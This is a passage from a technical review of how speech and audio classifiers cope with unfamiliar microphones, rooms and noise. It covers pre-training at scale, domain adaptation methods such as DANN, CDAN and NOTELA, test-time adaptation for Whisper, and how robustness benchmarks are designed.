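The impulse responses lowered CP-ResNet's accuracy by a point here, but in 2023 they raised its overall accuracy on one-second clips by 2.6 points. The later system used several other augmentations, which may already have supplied the benefit. BEATs, like PaSST, gained almost nothing from the impulse responses. Training on CochlScene even made BEATs worse, so more variety doesn't always help a model already trained on a much larger collection.

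### Is scale enough?

If pre-training on YouTube clips makes augmentation nearly unnecessary, a developer might collect as much varied audio as possible, as OpenAI did for Whisper. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, trained it on 680,000 hours of online audio with existing transcripts, many of them imperfect. They wanted a recogniser that would work in new conditions without *fine-tuning* (further training on data from the task at hand). The original models used no augmentation and relied on the diversity of the data.

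To test this, Radford and colleagues compared Whisper with a version of wav2vec 2.0 that had learned to transcribe from LibriSpeech's audiobook readings. They chose the pair because both had the same word error rate on clean LibriSpeech recordings:

| Test recordings | wav2vec 2.0 | Whisper Large V2 |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, clean | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| TED talks | 10.5% | 4.0% |
| Common Voice, volunteers reading sentences | 29.9% | 9.0% |
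| CallHome, phone calls | 34.8% | 17.6% |
| CHiME-6, dinner parties | 65.8% | 25.5% |
| AMI meetings, headset microphones | 37.0% | 16.9% |
| AMI meetings, one distant microphone | 67.6% | 36.4% |

Whisper and the other model performed about equally well on the test set in the first row, but Whisper made 55.2% fewer errors on average across the 13 other test sets.

The test sets in this comparison differ in accent, topic and speaking style as well as in channel. Whisper is also a larger model, but size can't explain its whole advantage. The smallest Whisper, with 39 million parameters, made more than twice as many errors on clean LibriSpeech as the large one, yet roughly matched the best LibriSpeech model on the other test sets. Part of the advantage may come from the scoring. Radford and colleagues wrote the software that standardises spelling and formatting before errors are counted, and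 they warn that it may favour Whisper's transcription style.

The two AMI rows come closest to isolating the effect of the channel, because they contain the same kind of meetings recorded on different microphones. Moving from the headset to the distant microphone adds 19.5 points to Whisper's error rate and 30.6 to wav2vec 2.0's. Whisper's relative increase is larger, as its error rate more than doubles while wav2vec 2.0's rises by 83%. Distance remains a serious problem for both models, although Whisper starts from a much lower error rate.

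More data of the same kind brought less and less. Radford and colleagues trained medium-sized models on parts of the collection, and averaged their word error rates over 12 English test sets:

| Hours of training audio | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| 3,405 | 30.5% |
| 13,621 | 14.4% |
| 54,486 | 10.9% |
| 681,070 | 9.9% |

The last step uses 12.5 times as much data and lowers the error rate by one point. Radford and colleagues suggest that the models were approaching human accuracy, or that they needed to be larger or train for longer. The experiment varies the amount of audio, but each subset probably contains much the same mixture of microphones and rooms as the full collection. The results therefore don't show the effect of greater variety.

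Newer tests only partly support the common view, stated in the 2025 review *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era*, that Whisper is inherently robust to a wide range of acoustic conditions because its training data is vast and diverse. Whisper made far fewer errors than wav2vec 2.0 on the real noisy recordings that Li and colleagues used, but even the best recognisers in the FFASR benchmark made many errors in the noisiest rooms.

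### Does accuracy on familiar data predict accuracy on new data?

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Speech Command Recognition Models to Noise* (Baranger and Maison, 2025) examines whether spoken keyword models that do better on familiar recordings also reliably do better on others. If they did, developers could work on ordinary accuracy and expect robustness to follow. Baranger and Maison trained 40 networks of five types, with 20,000 to 37 million parameters, on 25 hours of one-second commands such as "yes" and "no".

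The researchers trained each network once on the original recordings and once on copies with added noise. The noise came from vehicles and motors, gunshots and explosions, or both, at random SNRs between −5 and 25 decibels. They then tested the networks on clean commands and on the same commands with noise at an SNR of 5 decibels.

After clean training, accuracy on clean speech explained 71% of the variation in noisy accuracy in a linear fit to the 40 results ($R^2 = 0.71$). The relationship was clearest among the 30 best networks. After noise training, clean accuracy explained more than 87% of the variation. The fitted line was also flatter, so a network that was slightly worse on clean speech was no longer much worse in noise. Network size predicted noisy accuracy less well, and some small networks beat larger ones even in noise.

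The prediction worked less well for speech from other collections, where noise training could even do harm. The table gives the lowest error rate in each situation. The last row replaces the spectrogram with the internal features of HuBERT, a large pre-trained speech model:

| Input and training | Clean commands | Noise from training | New noise of the same kinds | Noise from another collection | Common Voice |
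|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrogram, clean | 2.7% | 13.2% | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.8% |
| Spectrogram, noise | 2.1% | 4.8% | 5.5% | 6.1% | 5.4% |
| HuBERT, noise | 1.5% | 5.3% | 6.3% | 6.8% | 2.0% |

Noise training cut the errors by half or more for every kind of noise, including kinds absent from training. On Common Voice, however, the lowest error rate almost doubled. The unfamiliar speakers to which Baranger and Maison attribute this can't be the whole explanation, because the speakers in the clean test were also new and the error there fell. Common Voice also differs in microphones, rooms and accents, and training on engine and gunshot noise didn't prepare the networks for those differences.

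Using HuBERT's features removed the damage and gave the best result on Common Voice, but required much more computation. Training with noise on spectrograms still gave slightly better results on noisy audio.

Baranger and Maison's measure of robustness has the same weakness as the device generalisation score. It compares the gap between accuracy on familiar and new data before and after a change in training. On Common Voice, the measure improved greatly with vehicle noise, although average accuracy fell.

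### Does variety remove the problem or move it?

PaSST is the strongest evidence for the view that varied pre-training removes most of the problem. On ten-second clips, without augmentation, its accuracy was 5.8 points lower on unseen devices than on device A. The gap for CP-ResNet, which had no pre-training, was 20.6 points.

PaSST's results also support the view that pre-training only moves the problem to conditions missing from the data. On one-second clips, its gap grew to 15.8 points. Shorter clips contain less information, but that alone probably doesn't explain the increase, because CP-ResNet's gap hardly changed, at 22.5 points. PaSST's pre-training had covered many devices but only one clip length, and it was much less robust to device changes at another length.

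Later training can also undo the benefit of varied pre-training. Primus and Widmer's transformer was pre-trained too, but it was then trained to classify scenes using only recordings from device A. Without normalisation, it did far worse on other devices. Morocutti and colleagues trained PaSST on six devices, so some variety in the final stage seems necessary even after varied pre-training.

The second view fits more of the evidence, though it doesn't make pre-training less valuable. Whisper has a large advantage over models trained on audiobooks, and most people record in common conditions. The remaining errors occur mainly in distant, noisy or heavily processed speech, which is probably less common among online recordings with transcripts.

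Some of those errors aren't caused by the training data, because noise can destroy the information in a recording. But people made few errors on samples from WildASR, so the recognisers could probably have avoided many of their errors on it.

A direct test would keep the hours of training audio fixed and vary only the number of rooms and devices it comes from. None of these studies did this for speech. OpenAI released the Whisper models and the code to run them, but not the training recordings, so a developer can't check whether they include audio like that from a particular call centre or factory.

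## Can a trained model be adapted to a new device or room?

Training on varied recordings prepares a model for microphones and rooms in general. A developer who knows where the model will run can also adjust it with recordings from that device or room. Researchers call this *domain adaptation*. The methods differ mainly in the data they need. The most demanding use labelled recordings from the new device. Others use simultaneous recordings from the old and new devices, or only unlabelled recordings from the new one. A few use only the clip the model is about to process.

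### Labelled recordings from the new device

A developer who has labelled recordings from the new device or room can continue training the model on them. *Low-Complexity Acoustic Scene Classification with Device Information in the DCASE 2025 Challenge* (Schmid, Primus and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this approach on one-second clips from the TAU data. Each test clip came with the name of its device, or the label "unknown" if the training data included no recordings from that device.

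The organisers' baseline was a small convolutional network. They first trained a general model on six devices, using Freq-MixStyle, then made six copies and trained each one further on a single device. Clips from unknown devices went to the general model. The table shows the accuracies (those for groups of simulated devices are averages of the published values):

| Device | General model | Model for each device |
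|---|---|---|
| A, binaural recorder | 62.8% | 64.0% |
| B, Galaxy S7 | 52.9% | 55.9% |
| C, iPhone SE | 54.2% | 59.1% |
| S1–S3, simulated, seen | 49.6% | 50.0% |
| S4–S6, simulated, unseen | 46.0% | 46.0% |
| All nine | 50.7% | 51.9% |

The overall gain is small partly because a third of the devices couldn't benefit. The two phones gained 3.0 and 4.9 points, but the simulated devices seen in training gained only about half a point. These simulated devices differ from device A mainly by a fixed frequency response, and Freq-MixStyle may already have dealt with much of that difference.

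The winning system scored 61.5% on the final test, compared with 53.2% for the baseline, but most of this lead came from changes other than fine-tuning for each device. Karasin and colleagues, who built the system, found that this fine-tuning added 0.7 to 1.0 points, depending on the network. When they used three larger networks as teachers, their small network scored 59.8% on the development data before the fine-tuning and 60.3% after it. The fourth-place team scored 59.3% on the final test without any adjustment for the device.

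### Learning new conditions without forgetting the old ones

Keeping a separate copy of the model for each device works only if the system can identify which device made a recording. A single model trained further on only new recordings tends to lose what it learned before, which is called *catastrophic forgetting*. Mixing in the old recordings would prevent this, but the developer may no longer have them.

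Casciotti, Mulimani and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Agnostic Incremental Learning for Sound Classification*, describe a DCASE task on this problem. Systems had to recognise ten sounds, such as barking and footsteps, in three domains that arrived one after another. Teams received a network trained on the first domain, but none of the recordings it was trained on. They trained it on 139 minutes of audio from the second domain, then on 275 minutes from the third without reusing the second domain's recordings. The test clips came from all three domains, without domain labels.

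The supplied network contains *batch normalisation* layers, which subtract a stored average from each internal feature and divide the result by a stored standard deviation. The baseline learns a separate set of these layers for each domain and shares all other layers across domains. It classifies each clip with every set and keeps the prediction with the lowest *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty that is low when one class gets nearly all the probability.

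This choice often went wrong, because a network can be confident and mistaken. On the development recordings from the second and third domains, the baseline averaged 52.5%. When the organisers told it the correct domain, it averaged 63.8%. The final results were:

| System | First domain | Second domain | Third domain | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 89.2% | 49.7% | 42.2% | 60.3% |
| Second place | 91.7% | 79.7% | 62.4% | 78.8% |
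| Winner | 87.1% | 81.5% | 70.3% | 79.6% |

In *Domain-Incremental Audio Classification Using Domain-Specific Experts and Prototype Classifier*, the winning team, Park, Lim and colleagues (2026), avoided choosing a domain by passing every clip through five networks. They trained the networks at different stages and never changed a network after its stage ended. A small classifier compares the networks' combined features with a typical pattern for each sound. Some networks also trained on artificial spectrograms, which the team generated from the earlier networks to replace the missing recordings.

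Using several different networks helped most. Removing the two trained from scratch on a single domain lowered accuracy on the development recordings from about 77% to 63.5%. The artificial spectrograms helped less.

DCASE didn't disclose where the three domains came from, so the results don't show how well these methods work when only the device changes.

### Paired recordings without labels

Labelling takes time, but running two devices side by side is relatively cheap. Primus, Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Parallel Audio Recordings to Enforce Device Invariance*, used such pairs to train a network to produce the same output for both recordings. With $x_i^A$ and $x_i^B$ for two recordings of the same moment, and $\phi$ for the $d$ numbers that a chosen layer produces, training minimises

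$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{n\,d} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert \phi(x_i^A) - \phi(x_i^B) \rVert_2^2$$

The first term penalises misclassified recordings from device A. The second penalises different outputs for two recordings of the same place, such as a metro station, so it needs no labels. The second term would be useless alone, because a network could satisfy it by giving every clip the same output.

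Primus and colleagues trained the network on 8,645 labelled clips from device A and on 540 ten-second moments that device A and two phones had recorded simultaneously. Accuracy on the phones rose from 35.3% to 59.2%. They compared this with *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), which makes the features of the devices similar on average without using the paired recordings. With MMD, accuracy on the phones reached 49.2% at best.

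The researchers chose these settings by their accuracy on the test recordings, so both figures are biased upward. A developer without labels can't tune this way and would be better served by the paired method, whose worst setting (48.8%) was almost as good as the best MMD setting. The worst MMD setting scored 23.3%, well below no adaptation.

Pairing helped less when the model was also trained on labels for the phone recordings. Ordinary training with those labels gave 61.2% without the paired term and 64.4% with it. The unlabelled pairs had therefore provided most of the benefit of labels, although the training settings differed slightly.

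### What unlabelled recordings can guarantee

Often a developer has labelled recordings from the old device and only unlabelled ones from the new device, made at other times and places. Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2007 how large the error on the new device can then be. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, explain the result for two classes. Leaving out a term for the limited number of recordings, it is

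$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d(S,T) + \lambda^*$$

Here $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ are the error rates of a classifier $h$ in the source and target domains. The last term, $\lambda^*$, is the smallest possible sum of the two error rates for any single classifier of the kind in use. The distance $d$ compares how often two such classifiers, $h$ and $h'$, disagree in each domain:

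$$d(S,T) = 2 \sup_{h,\,h'} \big| P_S(h \neq h') - P_T(h \neq h') \big|$$

The proof is short. Let $h^*$ be the best joint classifier. Whenever $h$ is wrong about a phone recording, either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two disagree, so

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_T(h^*) + P_T(h \neq h^*)$$

The definition of $d$ implies that $h$ and $h^*$ disagree at most $\tfrac{1}{2}d$ more often on the phone than on device A. At least one of them is wrong whenever they disagree, so their disagreement rate on device A is at most $\varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_S(h^*)$. Adding these terms gives the bound.

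Suppose a classifier mislabels 15% of the recordings from device A, and the rate at which any two classifiers disagree differs by at most 10 points between device A and the phone. If the classifier with the lowest combined error on both devices has an error of 3% on device A and 5% on the phone, then the first classifier's error on the phone is at most 15 + 10 + 3 + 5 = 33%.

A developer can estimate the first two terms, but not $\lambda^*$, because that requires labels from the phone. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, describe a practical estimate of a closely related distance. It involves training a classifier to tell the two domains apart and measuring its error $\epsilon$ on new examples:

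$$\hat{d} = 2(1 - 2\epsilon)$$

The distance ranges from 0, when the classifier can only guess ($\epsilon$ is 50%), to 2, when it always succeeds. At 2, half the distance is 1, so the bound allows an error of 100%. Salvi and colleagues found that phones are very easy to recognise, so the bound gives almost no guarantee for features that retain the device's characteristics.

### Training features to hide the device

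Ganin and colleagues' method, the *domain-adversarial neural network* (DANN), tries to reduce the distance by removing the device from the features. It has three parts:

- A feature network turns each spectrogram into a list of numbers.
- A label classifier predicts the scene from these numbers. It learns only from labelled source recordings.
- A domain classifier predicts from the same numbers whether the recording came from the source or the target device.

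With $L_y$ for the error in the scene labels and $L_d$ for the error in the domain labels, the method works with

$$E = L_y - \beta L_d$$

Training adjusts the domain classifier to lower $L_d$, and adjusts the feature network to lower $L_y$ and raise $L_d$. A *gradient reversal layer* between the features and the domain classifier lets ordinary training do both. It passes the features on unchanged, but reverses the sign of the corrections that come back. If a change to the feature network would make the phone easier to recognise, training moves the network in the opposite direction. After training, the developer discards the domain classifier.

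DANN matches the features of the two devices as a whole, so it could match parks on the phone with stations on device A. The *conditional domain-adversarial network* (CDAN), from *Conditional Adversarial Domain Adaptation* (2017), also gives the domain classifier the predicted scene by multiplying every feature by every class probability. If the features are 2 and 1, and the prediction is 90% park and 10% station, the domain classifier receives 1.8 and 0.9 for the park and 0.2 and 0.1 for the station. The domain classifier can then compare likely parks on one device with likely parks on the other.

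*Robust Domain Adaptation* (2020) argues that CDAN gains no theoretical advantage from giving its domain classifier the predictions as well as the features, because a sufficiently powerful classifier could compute the predictions from the features. Any advantage must therefore come from easier training in practice. CDAN also relies on predictions for the target device, which may be wrong, especially at the start of training.

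### DANN and CDAN on five devices

*Device Invariance using Domain Adaptation on Acoustic Scene Classification*, from July 2026, compares the two methods on PaSST and two convolutional networks. One of these networks, DcaseNet, is pretrained on several DCASE collections, and the other has only two layers and no pretraining.

The researchers trained each network on the labelled clips from device A. They then adapted it to one other device at a time, using 750 unlabelled clips from that device, and tested it on 330 new ones. They used no data augmentation.

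| Test device | PaSST, none | PaSST, DANN | DcaseNet, none | DcaseNet, DANN | DcaseNet, CDAN | Small CNN, none | Small CNN, DANN | Small CNN, CDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84.5% | | 72.2% | | | 61.2% | | |
| B, phone | 63.5% | 73% | 58.0% | 71.1% | 71.1% | 24.3% | 38.6% | 33% |
| C, phone | 65.0% | 74% | 58.3% | 67.1% | 69.9% | 24.6% | 55% | 48% |
| S1, simulated | 64.5% | 65% | 54.5% | 72% | 71.8% | 24.9% | 20% | 48% |
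| S2, simulated | 61.0% | 74% | 54.8% | 70% | 70.6% | 23.7% | 18% | 26% |
| S3, simulated | 65.5% | 74% | 57.8% | 68.4% | 68.4% | 25.2% | 26% | 36% |

Without adaptation, PaSST averages about 64% on the five new devices, more than 20 points below its score on device A. DANN raises its score to 73% or 74% on four of them but hardly changes it on S1. DcaseNet recovers almost all of its loss with either method. The paper's text gives that loss as 5%, but its table shows a drop of about 15 points. DcaseNet's pretraining data may also have included some of these devices, which would make adaptation easier.

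DANN greatly improves the small network's accuracy on the phones but lowers it on S1 and S2. With only 330 test clips, each result has a margin of error of about five points, so these two losses could be partly chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the lack of any real improvement across the three simulated devices. CDAN raises the small network's accuracy on all five devices, but the average is still only 38%.

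CDAN didn't converge on PaSST, so the table has no results for that combination. The label classifier collapsed during training. The researchers suspect that PaSST's features vary more than those of a convolutional network, which would make the predictions CDAN relies on less stable, but they call this evidence preliminary.

The study does not show whether adaptation is worth doing when a developer could also vary the training data. When Morocutti and colleagues trained PaSST on labelled clips from six devices, it reached 74.3% on unseen simulated devices. This is about as good as DANN's best results for PaSST, although the test devices were different. Researchers would have to test DANN in combination with Freq-MixStyle or microphone responses to find out what it adds.

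### When matching the features makes things worse

Adversarial training can remove all trace of the device from the features and still increase the error. Suppose half the recordings from device A are of parks and half are of metro stations, but 90% of the recordings from a phone are of parks. If the features have the same distribution on both devices, the classifier must predict "park" equally often for both. A classifier that is always right on device A therefore labels half the phone recordings "park", so it mislabels at least 40% of the phone recordings.

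More generally, let $p_S$ and $p_T$ be the shares of parks in the two domains and $q$ the share of "park" answers, which is now the same in both. The error rates are at least $|q - p_S|$ and $|q - p_T|$, so

$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T \ge |p_S - p_T|$$

*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) gives a similar limit for any number of classes. The limit applies to every method that matches features.

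Matching can fail even when the class frequencies are equal. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, adapted here to the two devices, a feature lies between −1 and 0 for device A and between 1 and 2 for the phone. Stations occupy the upper half of device A's range and the lower half of the phone's. The rule "station if the value is between −0.5 and 1.5" classifies every recording correctly on both devices.

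A network could match the two ranges by adding 1 to every value from device A and subtracting 1 from every value from the phone. Both ranges then run from 0 to 1, but stations are above 0.5 on one device and below 0.5 on the other. Any rule now gets each value right on exactly one device, so the two error rates add up to 100%. The Ben-David bound still holds because matching reduced the distance $d$ to zero but raised $\lambda^*$ from 0 to 1. A developer without target labels can't detect this increase.

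According to *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (2018), Zhao and colleagues observed this effect with images of digits. Accuracy on the target domain rose quickly at first, then fell while accuracy on the source domain kept improving. The fall was greater when class frequencies differed more between the domains. The device study was unlikely to reveal this problem because its devices had recorded the same kinds of place in similar proportions.

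### Bird sounds, without the original training data

DANN and CDAN need the source recordings during adaptation. A conservation group that downloads a bird classifier may have only the model and its own unlabelled soundscapes. Adapting a model under these conditions is called *source-free domain adaptation*.

Boudiaf, Denton and colleagues (2023), in *In Search for a Generalizable Method for Source Free Domain Adaptation*, tested several methods on a classifier trained on Xeno-Canto recordings. They adapted it to 75% of the soundscapes from each region and tested it on the rest. They had no labels for choosing settings in those regions, so they chose them on labelled soundscapes from a separate region, the High Sierras. The scores are mean average precision (mAP), which is high when the classifier ranks the species in a clip above those that are absent:

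| Region or collection | No adaptation | AdaBN | TENT | Pseudo-labels | NOTELA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Nevada | 56.2% | 47.0% | 50.0% | 62.8% | 66.0% |
| Powdermill | 50.9% | 38.8% | 46.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |
| Hawaii | 51.8% | 30.7% | 32.4% | 28.0% | 65.5% |
| Caples | 48.7% | 41.8% | 43.7% | 54.0% | 58.5% |
| SSW | 53.0% | 49.3% | 20.2% | 38.6% | 67.1% |
| Colombia | 46.6% | 43.8% | 45.7% | 47.6% | 50.6% |

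*AdaBN* recalculates the averages and standard deviations in the batch normalisation layers from the new recordings. It lowered the score everywhere, although a similar correction worked for Mezza and colleagues on phone recordings from cities. This may be because the phones had recorded the same mix of scenes as device A, whereas the averages here reflect a different forest and different species as well as a different recorder.

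*TENT* adjusts the normalisation layers to lower the entropy of the predictions. This is risky when a clip can contain any number of species, because the classifier gives each species its own probability. If it gives a distant bird a probability of 20%, the quickest way to lower the entropy is to reduce that probability to zero. Boudiaf and colleagues found that TENT can reduce every species' probability to zero. When they restricted the test to clips with a single species, TENT raised accuracy at Powdermill from 51.4% to 74.3%, but still lowered it in the Sierra Nevada from 29.9% to 7.3%.

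With *pseudo-labels*, the classifier trains on its own most probable answers. This raised the score by 8.2 points in the region used to choose the settings, but lowered it by almost 24 points in Hawaii. Several other methods improved at first and then got worse, so a user would have to decide when to stop without labels to check the results against.

Boudiaf and colleagues' method, NOTELA, also trains the classifier on its own predictions, but with two safeguards. It randomly switches off parts of the network while training it to reproduce those predictions, so the network can't rely on a few fragile cues. It also gives similar labels to clips with similar internal features, because these features may still group the calls sensibly when the predicted probabilities have become unreliable.

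NOTELA improved the score in all six tests. The gains in the table were 4.0 to 14.1 points, but only 1.7 to 9.0 points when every species counted equally. In most regions, common species seem to have benefited more than rare ones.

### Adapting to a single clip

*Test-time adaptation* adjusts a model while it is in use. In its strictest form, the model adapts to one clip, processes it and returns to its original state. Most methods lower the entropy of the predictions, which *Test-Time Adaptation for Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) defines for $C$ classes with probabilities $p^c$ as

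$$H(p) = -\sum_{c=1}^{C} p^c \log p^c$$

Adjusting a recogniser's normalisation layers to make it more certain about a clip can help because all the words in the clip share the same channel. A change that makes the recogniser more certain about most of the words may also compensate for the channel, and so help with the unclear ones.

But lowering entropy doesn't necessarily reduce errors. Suppose the spoken word is "kitchen", and a recogniser gives "chicken" a probability of 60% and "kitchen" 40%. The entropy is 0.67 nats. Raising "chicken" to 90% lowers the entropy to 0.33 nats but makes the recogniser more certain of the wrong word.

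Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Entropy Minimization in Test-Time Adaptation for Autoregressive Models*, tried to make the method more reliable for Whisper, which predicts each piece of text from the audio and the text so far. The usual approach takes Whisper's single best transcript $y$ and lowers the entropy at each step of it. Huang and colleagues show that this ignores part of the problem, because changing the model also changes which transcripts it produces. With $\pi$ for the probability of a transcript and $\hat{H}(y)$ for the sum of the entropies along it, the complete direction of change is

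$$\nabla H = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\hat{H}(y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\nabla \hat{H}(y)\big]$$

The second term lowers the uncertainty within each transcript, as the usual approach does. The first shifts probability from transcripts with high uncertainty to those with low uncertainty. To estimate both terms, the researchers generate 16 candidate transcripts, adjust only Whisper's normalisation parameters, and repeat this ten times for every utterance. In one version, the candidates come from *beam search*, which keeps several promising transcripts at each step instead of only the best one. The average word error rates for Whisper-base were:

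| Test recordings | No adaptation | Usual approach | Both terms | Both terms, beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten kinds of added noise | 22.5% | 21.9% | 20.8% | 19.2% |
| Six foreign accents in English | 19.4% | 18.8% | 17.1% | 16.2% |
| Seven other languages | 24.6% | 24.1% | 24.1% | 22.6% |

The usual approach raised the error rate for speakers with a Spanish accent from 18.3% to 19.5%, while both new versions lowered it. The new method also cut the large Whisper model's error rate in one kind of noise from 8.5% to 7.6%.

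Part of the improvement comes from beam search alone. In that noise, Whisper-base had an error rate of 27.4%. Beam search without adaptation reduced it to 24.7%, and the full method reduced it to 23.2%. In five of the six conditions where the researchers compared the two, adaptation gave an error rate 1.2 to 1.8 points lower than beam search alone, but on Polish it was 1.1 points higher. None of the tests changed only the microphone or the room, so they don't show how much of a new phone's effect the method could undo.

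Another way to limit self-reinforcing errors is to take the model's confidence into account. In *SLM-TTA* (2025), which adapts spoken language models, entropy minimisation first lowered the error rate on a LibriSpeech test from 5.83% to 5.23%, but further steps raised it to 5.49%. With a confidence threshold of 0.8, the error rate kept falling, to 4.99%.

The risk is greater when a model keeps its changes from one clip to the next, because an early mistake can affect every later prediction. Some methods therefore keep a second copy of the model that changes more slowly, and use its predictions as labels to train the first. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) lists AWMC, a speech recognition method meant to prevent collapse during continuous adaptation.

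The survey also notes that most of these speech methods have to calculate corrections through the whole feature encoder, which takes a lot of memory in a large model. Huang and colleagues' settings also require 160 candidate transcripts for each utterance. These demands may be acceptable for transcribing an archive overnight, but they would be difficult to meet on a phone that has to respond to "stop" immediately.

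## How should robustness to recording conditions be tested?

Varied training data and adaptation are worth their cost only if the model then works on phones and in rooms that supplied none of its training data. Test recordings can come from four sources:

| Source | What stays the same | What the test misses |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous recording on several devices | The sound and the moment | The effect of position, since devices can't all be in one place |
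| Replaying known speech through a loudspeaker | Words and voices, in any room | A live speaker, who turns and talks louder over noise |
| Digital simulation | Everything except the simulated effect | Whatever the simulation leaves out |
| Recordings from actual use | Nothing | The cause of an error |

The DCASE city recordings, made with four devices on one person, are an example of simultaneous recording.

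### Replaying speech in real rooms

Replaying existing speech recordings allows much larger tests because the speech is already transcribed. For *Voices Obscured in Complex Environmental Settings (VOICES) corpus*, Richey, Barrios and colleagues (2018) took 15 hours of LibriSpeech recordings by 300 people, played them in two furnished rooms, and recorded the sound with twelve microphones at once. Other loudspeakers added television, music or overlapping voices. The main loudspeaker turned ten degrees every hour to imitate head movements, and the researchers shuffled the recordings so that no voice always came from the same angle.

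A speech recogniser of the time had a word error rate of 9.3% on the original files, 19.0% in the smaller room without added noise, and 33.0% in that room with overlapping voices. Testing in one room is not enough, because distance alone doesn't predict the error. In a speaker verification test at about two metres, the equal error rate was 13.0% in the smaller room but 10.9% in the larger one.

Mathur, Kawsar and colleagues (2020), in *Libri-Adapt*, replayed 100 hours of LibriSpeech to six microphones at once, each 15 centimetres from the loudspeaker in a quiet room. That is enough speech to train a recogniser on one microphone and test it on another. They did this with DeepSpeech2, which had a WER of 13.1% when both training and testing used the Matrix Voice. The results for the other five microphones were:

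| Microphone | Trained and tested on it | Trained on it, tested on Matrix Voice | Trained on Matrix Voice, tested on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReSpeaker | 12.7% | 28.0% | 16.1% |
| USB microphone | 11.4% | 20.6% | 13.3% |
| Shure MV5 | 10.2% | 25.0% | 12.6% |
| Nexus 6 phone | 12.3% | 26.2% | 13.1% |
| PlayStation Eye | 11.4% | 24.2% | 14.0% |

Switching from another microphone to the Matrix Voice added 8 to 15 points compared with training on the Matrix Voice, while switching from it to another microphone added only 1 to 3. The result in one direction therefore poorly predicts the result in the other, so a developer has to test from the microphone that supplied the training data.

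As in the *Mic2Mic* tests, the loudspeaker affects all the recordings alike, but the added noise isn't realistic. Mathur and colleagues recorded rain, wind and laughter separately on each microphone and mixed them with the speech digitally, so a microphone's noise suppression never processed speech and noise together. Software generated the British and Indian accents, using only a few voices. *Cross-domain Speech Recognition with Unsupervised Character-level Distribution Matching* (2021) used only the American speech because the accent data were not fully available.

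### What simulation leaves untested

An impulse response describes a device accurately only if doubling the input doubles the output. Gain control, noise suppression and clipping violate this condition. Suppose a phone's gain control raises a 50-decibel voice by 15 decibels and leaves a 70-decibel voice unchanged. The phone reduces the difference between them from 20 decibels to 5, but convolution with an impulse response applies the same gain to both and keeps the difference at 20. Clipping also goes undetected if the test sound is too quiet to cause it, as does noise suppression if the room is silent.

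*Acoustic scene classification in DCASE 2020 Challenge* simulates devices with dynamic range compression, which reproduces gain control only partly. To find out how much a simulation leaves out, a developer can play the same speech to the real phone at two levels 10 decibels apart. If any band of the spectrogram changes by more or less than 10 decibels, the phone is processing the sound in a way that no impulse response can reproduce.

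Simulations of noisy places can be too easy or too hard. *Interpretable Representation Learning for Speech and Audio Signals Based on Relevance Weighting* (2020) gives a recogniser's WER on real and simulated recordings from CHiME-3, an earlier challenge on noisy speech:

| Place | Simulated | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Bus | 13.7% | 22.5% |
| Café | 22.3% | 18.8% |
| Pedestrian area | 20.8% | 17.7% |
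| Street | 22.5% | 14.4% |

The averages, 19.8% and 18.4%, are close only because errors in opposite directions cancel. A developer relying on the simulation would expect buses to be the easiest place, but they were the hardest. Saini and colleagues' check of their simulated office against the real one is therefore worth repeating for every kind of room in a benchmark.

Recordings from actual use reflect the mixture of devices, rooms and habits a classifier will meet, but these factors change together, and labels can help to separate their effects. *Designing Neural Speaker Embeddings with Meta Learning* (2020) describes Speakers in the Wild, a dataset with human labels for each recording's microphone type, noise and degree of degradation. Some of its speakers also appear in VoxCeleb, a common training dataset, so the researchers removed the overlapping speakers before testing.

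The four sources work best together. Simulation can cover hundreds of conditions with little effort, replay can check the most important ones on real hardware, and a smaller set of recordings from actual use can show whether the test left out something important.

### Holding out devices and combining factors

A random split of clips puts the same phones, rooms and voices in the training and test data, so a robustness test has to hold out whole devices, rooms and speakers. The evaluation set of the 2019 VOiCES challenge, for example, contained 100 speakers in a room absent from the development data. In the DCASE challenge that Schmid and colleagues describe, the final test added five devices and two cities.

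Developers also need a separate group of devices for choosing settings. Suppose they compare ten equally good settings, and chance typically moves each result by 2.6 points. If the results vary independently, the highest-scoring setting will look about 4 points better than it is. Results on the same clips tend to rise and fall together, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. The DCASE development data include three devices that supply no training clips, but once a team has tuned its system on them, only the final test can measure how the system performs on unseen devices.

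Changing one factor at a time shows which one causes the errors. It doesn't show what happens when several change, as they do when a customer with an unfamiliar accent uses a new phone in the rain. The *Libri-Adapt* results allow a rough comparison for a recogniser trained on clean American speech:

| Change | Increase in WER |
|---|---|
| Microphone, from ReSpeaker to PlayStation Eye | 1.0 points |
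| Accent, from American to Indian | 18.1 points |
| Background, from quiet to rain | 18.6 points |
| Sum of the three | 37.7 points |
| All three at once | 29.8 points |

The combined increase is smaller than the sum, perhaps because the accent and the rain often cause errors in the same words. It could be larger than the sum in other cases, so developers have to measure it. The comparison is rough because the result for rain comes from the USB microphone. The results also vary between experiments. The paper gives WERs of 11.4%, 12.7% and 12.9% in different places for a recogniser trained and tested on clean American speech from the ReSpeaker. The microphone's effect of 1.0 points is smaller than that 1.5-point range.

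A report should give the result for every condition and show the worst result beside the mean. Schmid and colleagues' general model had a mean accuracy of 50.7%, but its accuracy ranged from 62.8% on device A to 42.6% on one simulated device. A measure of spread, such as the device generalisation score, can't replace these figures.

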